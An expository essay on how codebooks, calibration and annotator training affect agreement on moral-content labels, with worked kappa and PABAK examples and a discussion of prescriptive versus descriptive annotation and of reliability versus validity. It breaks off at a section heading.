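# How annotation guidelines and annotator training produce agreement on moral labels

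## Moral labels, codebooks and agreement statistics

In moral annotation, people called annotators, raters or coders read texts, usually short ones such as social media posts, and label the moral concerns each text expresses. Psychologists use the labels to study moral language in large collections of text, and computer scientists use them to train and test software that detects it automatically. Annotators usually agree poorly at first, and this can happen even when everyone is careful. *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a message that reads "Everything that is going on with abortion these days is reprehensible." One reader takes the writer for a secular liberal angry about violations of women's reproductive rights, and labels the post as a complaint about fairness. Another takes the writer for a conservative Christian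 who objects to abortion itself, and labels it as a concern with purity.

Both readers see a moral judgement and understand the words correctly, but they disagree about who is speaking, and the post does not contain that information. Hoover and colleagues, whose corpus has 35,108 labelled tweets, report that such cases are not rare and that annotators often have no systematic way to settle them.

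### The five moral foundations

Here, fairness and purity are technical terms from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account by Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt, Brian Nosek and others. In this theory, moral concerns fall into five pairs, each made up of a virtue and an opposing vice.

- Care/harm covers kindness and the protection of others, along with objections to making them suffer.
- Fairness/cheating covers justice, rights and equal treatment, along with objections to exploiting people.
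- Loyalty/betrayal covers devotion to one's own group, such as a family or a nation, along with objections to abandoning it.
- Authority/subversion covers respect for legitimate leaders, law and tradition, along with objections to defying them.
- Purity/degradation covers the idea that a body, an object or a way of life can be sacred, along with disgust at its contamination.

Hoover and colleagues had annotators label the virtue and the vice in each pair separately, because a post can condemn cruelty without praising kindness. A further label for posts with no moral content brings the total to eleven, and one post can have several labels. In some earlier work, they also asked annotators which foundation was dominant in a post. Annotators agreed well enough on whether a foundation was present but much less on which was dominant, so the team now recommends asking only about presence.

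### How a labelling project runs

Most projects follow roughly the same sequence. The team defines its categories, then writes a codebook of definitions, decision rules and examples for annotators to apply. Annotators using the codebook for the Twitter corpus first decide whether a post has moral content, then pick the foundation it seems most associated with, add any others, and note anything odd about the post. The codebook also lists anchor words for each label, such as "kill" and "suffer" for harm or "sacred" and "pure" for purity, and discusses ambiguous cases. A mention of prayer might point to purity, for instance, but also to care if the writer is praying for somebody's well-being. Annotators may mark both, but sparingly, so that they do not inflate how often a label appears.

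The thirteen annotators of the Twitter corpus were undergraduate research assistants trained in the theory over repeated sessions. Most projects also run calibration rounds, in which annotators label a practice batch separately, compare their answers and discuss the differences. The team then often revises the codebook, and sometimes the labels too. Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data*, treat this as a normal and useful part of writing a codebook, because the disagreements expose gaps in the definitions.

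The word "test" covers two steps that are easy to confuse. A qualification test scores annotators against pre-set answers, and they must pass it to join or stay in the project. A reliability test measures how far annotators agree with each other when they independently label a fresh sample, typically 10 to 30 per cent of the material. Conry-Murray and colleagues insist that the reliability test exclude any item discussed in practice, because the annotators already know the group's answer to it and agreement will come out too high. They suggest deciding in advance when practice ends, for example once all annotators have agreed on more than 90 per cent of items twice in a row.

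After that the annotators label the rest of the material, either dividing it among themselves or having several people label the same items. In the Twitter corpus at least three people labelled each tweet. When labels overlap, the team has to adjudicate, that is, turn several people's labels into one. It can defer to an expert, discuss each conflict or take a vote. Hoover and colleagues counted a label as present if at least half of the annotators had chosen it, so two out of four was enough. In the tweets about #MeToo, 2,533 of the final moral labels came from an even number of annotators, and 62.7 per cent of those rested on an exact split.

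Finally, the team reports its agreement, often with little else. Conry-Murray and colleagues reviewed 956 articles published in four psychology journals in 2020 and 2021 and found 200 in which people had coded open-ended material. Of those, 79 per cent gave an agreement statistic but only 36 per cent supplied any kind of codebook, so readers can often see how well the annotators agreed but not what rules they were applying.

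A team with low agreement usually goes back to an earlier step and changes something. What it should change depends on the cause. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, interviewed ten people from annotation teams, and distinguished several problems that all show up as disagreement. An annotator may have ignored the instructions (error). The instructions may leave the answer open (ambiguity), or the item may lack the information needed (impossibility). The answer may also depend on the annotator's own values (subjectivity). Better instructions can fix ambiguity. The abortion post looks more like a case of impossibility, with perhaps some subjectivity in which kind of writer comes to mind first. A codebook can still produce agreement on it by telling annotators to ignore the writer's likely politics or to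 use one label by default, but they still won't know what the writer meant. Low agreement also means something different depending on whether the project wants annotators to apply its view (prescriptive annotation) or report their own (descriptive annotation).

### Kappa, and what happens when a label is rare

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of posts on which two annotators gave the same answer, written Po for "observed". Its weakness is that two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

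kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Pe is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator kept their own overall rate of yes and no answers but assigned those answers to posts at random. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Negative values are possible but uncommon.

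Suppose two annotators decide, for each of 100 posts, whether it expresses fairness. Both answer yes to 20 posts and no to 60, and each answers yes to 10 posts where the other answers no. They agree on 80 posts, so Po = 0.80. Each answers yes to 30 posts, so by chance both would answer yes with probability 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 and both would answer no with probability 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. These sum to Pe = 0.58, so kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

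They then label the same number of posts for purity, which is much less common. Both answer yes to 2 posts and no to 78, and they again disagree on 10 each way. Po is still 0.80, but each answered yes only 12 times, so chance agreement is 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.79, and kappa falls to 0.05.

| | Common label (fairness) | Rare label (purity) |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes / both no | 20 / 60 | 2 / 78 |
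| Disagreements | 10 each way | 10 each way |
| Po | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pe | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| PABAK | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The last row is the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). For a yes/no label, PABAK is 2Po − 1, which sets chance agreement at one half however rare the label is. It depends only on Po, so it is the same in both columns.

Statisticians call this drop in kappa the "kappa paradox", but the example does not support the conclusion that kappa is broken for rare labels or that PABAK is the fairer figure. At least one annotator marked 22 posts as purity, and both marked only 2 of them, so anyone using their labels to collect purity posts would have reason to worry. PABAK obscures this disagreement because the 78 posts that neither marked raise it so much. Two people who each ticked "purity" at random on 12 per cent of posts would agree on about 79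 of the 100 posts and get a PABAK of 0.58, close to the 0.60 in the table.

Kappa can also mislead in the other direction, because when a label is rare, even careful annotators' occasional mistakes can outnumber the true cases. Conry-Murray and colleagues simulated two reasonably good coders sorting items into two categories. When the categories were equally common, the coders agreed on 82 per cent of items and kappa averaged .67. When one category made up 90 per cent of items, agreement stayed about the same but kappa dropped to .42. A low kappa on a rare label is weak evidence that the annotators were careless, but good evidence that the individual yes labels are unreliable.

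Most moral labels are rare, which tends to lower kappa and raise PABAK, as the Twitter corpus shows. In its Black Lives Matter tweets, loyalty has a kappa of .64 and a PABAK of .87, while purity has a kappa of .28 and a PABAK of .91, so the two statistics rank the labels in opposite orders. The final labels mark loyalty in 523 of those 5,257 tweets and purity in 108. In the hate speech subset, only 6 of 4,961 tweets ended up with the purity label. Kappa there is .10 and PABAK is .98, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 99 per cent. In the worked example in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics text from the University of York, raw agreement is lower, at 91.5 per cent, but the categories split roughly two to one and kappa is .80. For the Twitter corpus as a whole, the published table gives purity a kappa of .16 and a PABAK of .91. Every row has the same figures for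 the Hurricane Sandy tweets as for the whole corpus, so one of the two columns is probably a copying error. Hoover and colleagues conclude from the PABAK figures that agreement is reasonably high throughout, which seems generous for the rarest labels.

Prevalence also depends on how the team picked its posts. For each topic, the corpus team ranked tweets with an automatic score for each virtue and vice, took the 500 highest on each, and added 500 with scores near zero. This was sensible because moral posts are too scarce to find by random draw. However, the same annotators with the same codebook would probably show lower kappas on unselected tweets. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) say in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that kappa values can be compared between studies only in broad terms. Besides prevalence, Sim and Wright's *The kappa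 statistic in reliability studies* (2005), which the corpus team cites for PABAK, lists two influences on kappa: bias, where annotators use a label at different rates, and ratings that are not independent of each other.

### More annotators, and the customary thresholds

Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa applies the same formula to larger groups. Po becomes the share of annotator pairs who agree on a post, averaged over all posts, and Pe comes from the overall frequency of each label across the group. If two of three annotators mark a post as harm and the third does not, one pair in three agrees. The standard form of Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels on every post. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It allows missing labels and varying numbers of annotators, and it works for graded scales, where being one step apart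 can count for less than being four steps apart. For plain categories, alpha behaves much like the kappas and is also lower when labels are rare. Geijer and colleagues add that alpha does not distinguish systematic bias from random differences.

Researchers often use .70 as the threshold for acceptable agreement. Many also use the verbal bands from Landis and Koch's *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977), a paper on general statistical method that took its illustration from clinical diagnosis. On that scale .21 to .40 is "fair", .41 to .60 "moderate", .61 to .80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". The bands have no derivation that would carry over to moral labels. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study that uses them, calls them arbitrary and justifies them by their familiarity in the field. In the worked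 example above, the same 80 per cent agreement is rated "moderate" for fairness and "slight" for purity.

Harvey and colleagues found no consensus in the literature on an agreement threshold or on which of the many published indices to use. Their interviewees knew that high agreement does not imply correct labels, but aimed for it because they felt that outsiders would not accept the data without it. This creates pressure to reach a high number, which a team can do without labelling any better. In simulations by Conry-Murray and colleagues, two mediocre coders went from a kappa of .37 to .55 when a quarter of their matches came from items with missing data that both could trivially mark as missing. Merging two of three categories raised another pair's kappa from .65 to .71. Among six mediocre coders with a group agreement of .64, at least one pair exceeded .70 in 52 per cent of runs, so a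 team that reported only its best pair would look reliable about half the time.

### Reliability and validity

All of these statistics measure reliability, which is how consistent the labels would be if the labelling were repeated, for instance with other annotators. Validity is how well the labels capture the concept they are named after, such as "expresses concern about harm". Social scientists call that concept the construct.

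An example in the Twitter corpus codebook shows how annotators can agree on a wrong label. A user writes that they are going to "MURDER THAT DOG" because it is "just TOO CUTE". If a codebook had the rule "mark harm whenever the writer mentions killing", every annotator who followed it would mark this post as harm, and so would a new set of annotators next month. Reliability on the post would be perfect, but the label would be wrong because the writer is not expressing a concern about harm. Hoover and colleagues use the example to warn against reading too literally. They warn equally against guessing at what the author had in mind, which undermines agreement.

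Conry-Murray and colleagues point out that coders can agree because they share a misunderstanding, and recommend checking their labels against those of a "gold-standard coder" with real expertise in the subject. That helps when an expert can determine the right answer, but it may not help with moral content. Hoover and colleagues write that there is no objective criterion to compare a moral label with, and that consensus among some group is the closest substitute. This is awkward because agreement is the main evidence that moral labels mean anything, and one aim of training is to produce agreement.

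Kappa can rise after training for several reasons. If a project's kappa was 0.3 before training and 0.7 after it, the annotators may have learned to notice appeals to fairness that they used to overlook. They may equally have learned which label the codebook assigns to posts like the one about abortion, and now all give it whatever they think the writer meant, in which case reliability can rise with no gain in validity. The team may also have merged two categories or tested on a batch with more moral posts. Any mixture of these could produce the same trained-rater kappa, meaning a kappa computed on annotators who have been through a project's codebook, calibration and tests.

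## Labelling by a rule and labelling by one's own judgement

Whether a higher kappa is a good sign depends on what the team asked its annotators to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches to labelling for natural language processing (NLP). In the descriptive paradigm, the team encourages annotators to give their own view, and the dataset works like a detailed survey of beliefs. In the prescriptive paradigm, the team picks one belief, writes it into the guidelines and asks annotators to apply it even if they disagree with it. The terms come from linguistics, where descriptive work records how people use language and prescriptive grammar sets rules for how they should, and from a similar distinction in ethics.

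The choice depends on what the labels are for. A researcher studying how beliefs about hate speech vary needs descriptive labels, while an engineer enforcing a social media company's content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues consider neither paradigm superior, but they want teams to choose one and state their choice, because labels collected for one purpose are poorly suited to the other. Conflicting opinions make it hard to train software to behave in one specified way, and researchers can learn little about annotators' beliefs from labels that follow a rule.

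Röttger and colleagues also claim that most NLP projects had not made this choice. They say teams would give annotators a short definition, leave the rest to them, and end up with labels that neither captured a range of beliefs nor applied one belief consistently. Their survey of eleven English-language datasets on hate speech and abuse only partly supports this. They judged five of the datasets to be very close to one paradigm or the other, four to lean moderately towards one, and two to fit neither. In one of those two, annotators had eleven detailed criteria, but some required a personal judgement, such as whether a post uses a "problematic" hashtag. The survey was selective, so it can't show how common it is for datasets to fall between the paradigms. It is better evidence that teams leave the choice unstated. Even for the three most descriptive datasets, Röttger and colleagues had to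 infer from the wording of the prompts that the creators wanted subjective answers.

The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus also relied on both rules and the annotators' own judgement. Its annotators had a codebook to follow, but part of their task was to say which foundation a post seemed most associated with.

### The case for a written rule

If two people post nearly the same insult and a platform removes only one of the posts because the two moderators had different sensibilities, the user whose post was removed has a reasonable complaint, even if people disagree about which insults should be allowed. A policy has to be applied evenly, and software trained on a mixture of moderators' personal views won't do that. Taking a majority vote of three annotators doesn't solve this, because another three may vote the other way on a nearly identical post.

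Röttger and colleagues also argue that written guidelines make the encoded belief visible, so people outside the project can review it and object to it. A dataset built from majority votes encodes a view too, but nobody has written it down. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) are much more sympathetic to keeping disagreement, but they agree that when aggregation sets the boundary of a concept, it is hard to say where the boundary lies, and so hard to contest it even when it is unfair.

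In a prescriptive project, the team can also act on disagreement. It corrects the label if an annotator applied the guidelines wrongly, and rewrites the guidelines if they were unclear or incomplete. In a descriptive project, the team has no specified answer to compare labels with, so it has trouble telling a considered difference of opinion from an accidental click.

Labelling by a rule, however, requires someone who knows the topic and the material well enough to write the guidelines, and annotators need training and time to use them. The team also has to decide whose beliefs the guidelines should reflect. Röttger and colleagues warn that this can shut out minority views if marginalised people have no part in the decision. For moral labels, that exclusion seems to me a much bigger problem than the effort of training annotators.

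### The case for keeping disagreement

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, attack the idea that a good dataset is one on which annotators agree. Their examples come mostly from medical text, where annotators read a sentence and choose the relation it expresses between two terms, such as a drug and a disease. They list seven beliefs about annotation that they call myths:

1. Every example has one correct interpretation.
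2. Disagreement between annotators is bad and teams should reduce it.
3. More detailed guidelines help.
4. One annotator per example is enough.
5. Experts produce better labels than non-experts.
6. All examples are equally good for training and testing.
7. Labels stay valid once a team has collected them.

Two sentences about typhus best illustrate their case against the second. One states that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus, and every annotator chose "treats". The other states that, when antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Annotators disagreed on this one, because a careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, while a quicker reader finds no clear statement of it. The split measures how clearly the sentence expresses the relation, and a single agreed label would discard that information.

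The third myth matters most for codebooks. Aroyo and Welty say that increasingly precise guidelines eliminate disagreement without improving quality, which they call "perfuming the agreement scores". Their example is a 2002 set of guidelines for labelling relations in text, which required annotators to assume that geographic relations never change. One sentence says that Monica Lewinsky came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital. Annotators had to label her as "located" in the capital, although on one clear reading she has just left it, and those who noticed this had no way to record it.

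This rule is bad, but it doesn't show that detailed rules fail in general. A rule about where the person is at the time of writing would also have produced agreement, and a better label. Aroyo and Welty's stronger example is a sentence about patients who show signs of a disease after receiving gadolinium, a contrast agent. Some annotators labelled the relation "cause" and others "side effect", and most experts could not tell from the sentence which it was. Any rule that forces a choice adds information the sentence does not contain. The abortion post from the previous section is similar.

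They do not treat all disagreement as information, and they count an annotator's work as low quality if the annotator consistently disagrees with the crowd and generally agrees with no other annotator. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but someone with a rare and carefully considered moral view would look much the same.

Researchers now call the broader position perspectivism. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) defines it as using data from different individuals to model the perspectives that shape their opinions. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. In the weak version, a team gathers many opinions but still reduces them to one label per item, by a vote or even in a meeting.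 The Twitter corpus arguably fits this version, since it had at least three annotators per tweet and a voting rule. In the strong version, the team keeps all the labels and uses them to train and evaluate its software.

Basile and colleagues also reject a sharp line between subjective and objective tasks, and cite low agreement in medicine, with a kappa of .25 for grading ovarian cancer slides and .23 for one task in reading heart traces. These figures make low agreement on moral labels seem less unusual. They are weaker support for the idea that disagreement reflects valid perspectives, because some of those doctors were presumably wrong.

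Fleisig and colleagues point out that an annotator whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, and that people mistake this for prejudice. But if the annotator belongs to the group that a post attacks and recognises an allusion that the others miss, the average is wrong. Training can hide this error more thoroughly than voting does. If a qualification test uses the majority's reading as the correct answer, this annotator may fail it and never label anything, which would raise the project's kappa.

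Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, add an economic reason to distrust agreement. They reviewed 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that workers in insecure jobs often give the answer they think the requester wants, because an honest one could cost them money. They see standardised rules as a choice to put procedure ahead of people's lived experience. The financial pressure to please the requester is most serious for projects that present their labels as what people think. Prescriptive projects ask for compliance openly, but a worker who complies out of fear is less likely to report that a rule makes no sense.

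### One post under both paradigms

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 people in the United States rate social media posts for 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. One post reads "Not all disabilities are visible!" Everyone who rated it agreed that it strongly expresses universal concern and does not express tradition. But some read it as a reminder to be humble about the conclusions we draw about other people, while others saw little or no humility in it.

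Suppose researchers on a descriptive project ask twenty people whether, in their own view, the post expresses humility, and eleven say yes. The researchers record all twenty answers and treat none as a mistake. They can then study what sort of person says yes. Epstein and colleagues found that for eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value predicted whether they would see it in a post. If the researchers instead publish the majority answer, they discard nine people's readings, and another twenty people might easily have produced the opposite label.

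A prescriptive project has to decide what counts as humility before anyone labels the post. If its rule were "mark humility when the writer urges readers to doubt their own judgement of others", nearly all twenty annotators would say yes. If the rule were "mark humility only when writers play down their own importance", nearly all would say no. Either rule could produce this agreement without changing anyone's view of humility. An annotator who says no under the first rule may have skipped the instructions, or may have noticed that it is unclear whether a slogan urges anyone to do anything. The team can ask which it was and fix the problem.

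Both of these prescriptive projects could report a kappa of 0.8 over all their posts, despite labelling this one in opposite ways. That kappa would be evidence that each team explained its rule clearly and that its annotators applied it consistently. But each team would also need to compare agreement with and without its detailed guidelines, because Röttger and colleagues note that a dataset of clear cases can have very high agreement with minimal guidelines. In their own comparison on hate speech, annotators with detailed guidelines reached a kappa of 0.78, while annotators giving their own view reached 0.20.

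In a descriptive project, a kappa of 0.8 means that these annotators happened to judge these posts alike. Such high agreement would be surprising for humility, and before generalising from it a researcher would want to know whether the annotators were, say, all students on the same course. A kappa of 0.2 would be an equally acceptable result. Röttger and colleagues say that under this paradigm such statistics can at best measure how subjective a task is, not the quality of the dataset or the performance of the annotators.

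An agreement score of 0.8 is hard to interpret when a team has asked annotators for their own judgement, had them discuss their differences and then dropped the outliers. Some of the agreement may come from a view the annotators shared from the start, and some from a rule they worked out together without writing it down. The score doesn't show how much comes from each.

### Where the rule runs out

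No codebook covers every post, and Röttger and colleagues accept that annotators must use their own judgement where the guidelines have gaps. They also accept that implicit biases can persist even where the guidance is explicit. Annotators rely on judgement in tasks unrelated to ethics too. *Subjectivity in the Annotation of Bridging Anaphora* (2025) concerns phrases that depend on something mentioned earlier, as "the door" depends on "a house". Its annotators had detailed guidelines but still had to judge whether there was a link, what the phrase linked to, and which type of link it was.

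Annotators may also stop consulting a rule that covers the case. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, gave two annotators twelve guidelines for deciding whether a sentence is subjective or objective. The pair reported relying more on their own criteria as the study went on, and looking at the guidelines mainly for hard sentences. Their agreement rose from an alpha of 0.54 on the first hundred sentences to 0.62 on the second hundred. The rise means little with two people and two different batches, but it shows that agreement need not fall when annotators consult the rules less. The pair may have absorbed the guidelines, as Ruggeri and colleagues acknowledge, or they may have had similar intuitions anyway. The labels alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, so the team wants annotators to record the guideline behind each label.

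Sometimes the categories themselves are at fault. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, studied a task in which each sentence from a commercial document was supposed to get exactly one label for the kind of benefit it claimed, such as efficiency or safety. Experts wrote nine yes/no criteria for the three kinds of benefit. Among sentences that met any criterion, nearly half met criteria for more than one kind. A team could train annotators to agree on one label for each of these sentences, but that agreement would hide the fact that the sentences make several claims at once. Rair and colleagues want teams to look for such overlaps before they commit to final labels. They add that a split vote on a single criterion may come from a vague boundary or from legitimate differences, and that their method does not distinguish between the two.

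Because of cases like these, Fleisig and colleagues treat the two paradigms as practices that many projects combine. Their example is a painting of a bird, which annotators may reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". A moral codebook could likewise allow either fairness or purity for the abortion post, forbid loyalty, and keep the annotators' split between the two permitted labels. This is still a mixture, but it avoids Röttger and colleagues' complaint about the middle ground because the team has said where the rule stops and personal judgement starts.

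Perspectivists have to make rules too. Fleisig and colleagues criticise them for often leaving open whose perspectives count and which disagreements are acceptable. Epstein and colleagues argue for perspectivism, but they trained participants on four posts with set answers, then excluded anyone who got fewer than two of four test posts right. Agreement was still low afterwards, with an average rank correlation between raters of 0.201, and they take this as a sign that the differences are real. That is plausible, but the test covered only two of the 19 values, and they describe their measure as extremely conservative. A long codebook might well have raised the correlation, and the two paradigms disagree about whether codebooks should be used to do that.

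### What to call the labels

Suppose a team writes a codebook for fairness and its trained annotators reach a kappa of 0.8. The team then has to decide whether to describe the published data as "a dataset of posts about fairness" or "a dataset of posts that meet our criteria for fairness".

Under the prescriptive paradigm, the second name is the accurate one, because annotators set aside their own ideas of fairness and each label records that a post met the criteria. There is also a practical reason to prefer it. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) cites work showing that datasets define similar concepts, such as abuse, aggression and toxicity, in different ways, which makes many of them incompatible. Anyone who merged the two humility datasets above because they had the same name would be training software on contradictory labels, even though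 the annotators within each dataset agreed very closely.

For a content policy, this more modest name is enough. A company has the authority to decide what its policy forbids, so "violates the policy" can be a correct label even if the policy is foolish. A research team has no such authority over fairness. If it instructs annotators in its codebook to "mark fairness when the writer mentions rights", it has taken a position on what fairness is, and that position could be wrong. A critic might object that people also complain about unequal shares without mentioning rights.

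The team could reply that "fairness" is merely the name of a code. That would answer the objection, but the rule would then no longer encode a belief that outsiders could challenge, which was one of the main advantages of writing it down. The dataset would also be much less interesting, because a psychologist who wants to know whether people talk more about fairness during a protest does not care how often a code appears.

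So the narrower name is the right default, and using the broader one requires a separate argument that the criteria identify fairness. High kappa among trained raters doesn't show this, because they would agree just as well on a rule that identified something else. The judgements of people who have never seen the codebook would be relevant evidence but not decisive, because a team may have good reasons to depart from common usage.

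The wording of the question alone can make labels based on criteria differ from people's own judgements. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues (2023) in which people judged the same items either factually, such as whether an outfit matches a description, or normatively, such as whether it breaks a dress code with that description. People were less likely to say that a rule had been violated than that the relevant features were present. If this carries over to moral labels, annotators using a codebook that breaks cheating down into checkable features will label more posts as cheating than people who are simply asked whether a post describes cheating. The team may regard the extra cases as ones that ordinary readers excuse too easily, but it would be misleading to present them as posts that people consider cheating.

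Descriptive datasets need qualified names too. Epstein and colleagues' ratings record the humility that a sample of Americans perceived in posts on X, so "perceived humility", with a description of the sample, would be a fair title. Fleisig and colleagues make a similar complaint about "toxicity", a term that is central to many datasets but often has no stated boundaries.

In prescriptive datasets, a few labels will not show whether a post met the codebook's criteria, because the codebook had a gap and the annotators used their own judgement. Fleisig and colleagues recommend releasing each annotator's labels where possible. This would help users find posts on which annotators filled a gap differently, but not gaps that they all filled in the same way.

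## Why reliability can rise while validity does not

Annotators who follow the rule "mark fairness when the writer mentions rights" will mark a post about a novelist selling the film rights to her book and skip a child's complaint that his sister got the bigger slice of cake. These mistakes don't lower their kappa because the annotators all make the same ones.

### Three sources of variation

Imagine that annotators score posts for fairness on a numerical scale. The scores differ from post to post, and their variance measures by how much. For any one annotator, this variance has three sources:

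- C, for construct: posts really do differ in how much they express a concern about fairness.
- R, for rule artefact: the codebook moves every trained annotator's score in the same direction for reasons unrelated to fairness, as with the film rights.
- E, for everything peculiar to one annotator, such as a misreading, a wrong click or a personal idea of what is fair.

If the three are unrelated to each other, the total variance is C + R + E. Two annotators trained on the same codebook have C and R in common but not E, so the correlation between their scores is

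reliability = (C + R) / (C + R + E)

Validity is the correlation between an annotator's scores and the construct itself. These have only C in common, which gives

validity² = C / (C + R + E)

With C and E fixed, a larger R increases the first figure and decreases the second. The split is only approximate for yes/no labels, but it is still relevant to kappa, because Cohen's kappa equals the correlation between two annotators' labels when they use a label equally often. In the earlier fairness example with 100 posts, kappa and the correlation are both 0.52.

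The table works through three cases with a total variance of 1. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real project.

| | C | R | E | Reliability | Validity | Validity, average of five annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | .40 | .05 | .55 | .45 | .63 | .85 |
| Trained on a narrow rule | .30 | .50 | .20 | .80 | .55 | .60 |
| Trained on a good rule | .70 | .10 | .20 | .80 | .84 | .91 |

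The untrained annotators work from only a short definition, and most of the variation in their scores is specific to each annotator. A narrow rule, such as the one about rights, cuts E by more than half. It also lowers C, because annotators stop marking complaints about fairness that don't mention rights, and it makes R ten times larger. Reliability rises from .45 to .80 while validity falls from .63 to .55. The good rule also gives a reliability of .80, but its validity is .84, so a team that computed only agreement could not tell the two rules apart.

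Averaging the scores of five annotators widens the gap in validity between the two groups. E differs from one annotator to the next, so averaging cuts it to a fifth, while C and R stay the same. For the untrained group, E drops from .55 to .11 and validity rises to the square root of .40/.56, or about .85. For the group trained on the narrow rule, validity rises only from .55 to .60, and adding more annotators could not raise it past about .61, because they would all learn the same rule.

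A project could reach a reliability of .80 by training one annotator or by averaging five untrained ones (.45/.56), and if its rule was narrow, the average would be far more valid. This advantage depends on the small R in the first row, but untrained people can also share a misconception. If their C were .25 and their R were .20, the reliability of one untrained annotator would still be .45, but the average of five would have a validity of only .67. Averaging also requires five times as many labels, and even with the small R, its validity only matches that of a single annotator trained on the good rule (.85 against .84).

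### What "reliability limits validity" leaves out

Measurement textbooks teach that reliability limits validity, and this follows from the split above. Because C can't be larger than C + R, validity can't exceed the square root of reliability. An annotator with a reliability of .45 can have a validity of at most .67, and one with a reliability of .80 can have a validity of at most .89. Training on the narrow rule raised the limit from .67 to .89, but actual validity fell.

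In classical test theory, the reliable part of a score is whatever would stay the same if somebody repeated the measurement. That includes any mistake that everyone repeats, so it is misleading to treat the reliable part as signal and the rest as noise.

Harvey and colleagues divide measurement into stages, and R can enter at more than one of them. A team first defines its concept explicitly and then turns the definition into instructions. If the team defines fairness as respect for legal rights, the definition is too narrow, and annotators who apply it perfectly would agree with one another but still miss the cake example. If the definition is sound but the instructions reduce it to a keyword, agreement would also be high, but the team can keep the definition and rewrite the instructions.

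Annotators can also converge without a rule. *Rating, Judges and Fairness*, a note on test scoring, argues that raters who know that agreement is preferable are less independent, because each considers the other when choosing a score. It calls the result "artificial security". In a moral annotation project, an annotator who has been through several calibration rounds may label a post as purity because she expects her colleagues to.

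### What goes missing when E shrinks

E contains both slips and stable personal judgement. Two annotators can each be consistent and still disagree, as when one always sees a complaint about high taxes as a concern about fairness and the other never does.

In a prescriptive project both parts of E are error, but in a descriptive one the personal part is data. An agreement statistic doesn't separate the two parts, though having the same annotators relabel the same posts some weeks later would help separate them.

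Suppose .15 of the untrained annotators' E comes from slips and .40 from personal judgement, and training cuts E from .55 to .20. Eliminating slips can account for at most .15 of that .35 drop. At least .20 must therefore come from personal judgements that the labels no longer record, though the annotators may still hold them.

### The attenuation paradox

Reliability can rise without validity rising even when annotators share no error. Test theorists discovered this in the 1940s, as Engelhard (1993) recounts in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* In classical theory, random error weakens, or attenuates, the correlation between a test and whatever it measures, so a more reliable test should be more valid. But in 1946 Tucker considered a test of equally difficult questions. If each question were perfectly reliable, every examinee would get either all of them right or all of them wrong, so the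 test would have only two possible scores. It would be completely consistent, but it would not distinguish an examinee just above the questions' level from one far above it.

Jane Loevinger named the attenuation paradox in 1954. She argued that validity should rise steadily with the most basic concept in psychological testing, and that reliability does not meet this requirement. Her paper, as quoted in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, also noted that Harold Gulliksen, who seems to have discovered the problem in 1945, left it out of his later summary of test theory.

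When five annotators each answer yes or no about a post, the number of yes answers is like the score on a test with five equally difficult questions. Suppose the degree of fairness follows a bell curve across posts, and each annotator says yes when a post seems to be above the midpoint, but perceives it with some random error. If the kappa between annotators is .33, the number of yes answers has a correlation of .83 with the true degree of fairness. The correlation rises to .87 at a kappa of .59, but falls to .80 at a kappa of 1, because every post then gets either zero or five yes answers, and a mild complaint gets the same score as a furious one.

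The loss is modest, and in this example it begins only when kappa is around .6, which many moral labels never reach. In *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, Lord (1954) similarly thought that people greatly exaggerated how often the paradox occurs in achievement and aptitude tests. He considered the ordinary correlation coefficient inadequate, and when he used one that allows for curved relationships, he still found the paradox, but over a smaller range.

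Lord also thought that how well a test supports a specified decision about a specified person is more basic than an overall validity figure. In annotation, a moderator who only needs to know whether each post crosses a fixed line loses nothing when annotators agree perfectly, provided that they agree on the right line. A psychologist who wants to know how strongly posts express fairness would rather have some disagreement on the borderline ones. For most moral labels, though, an artefact that trained annotators share seems a bigger danger than too much agreement, since it can reduce validity at any level of agreement.

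### Simulating errors that coders share

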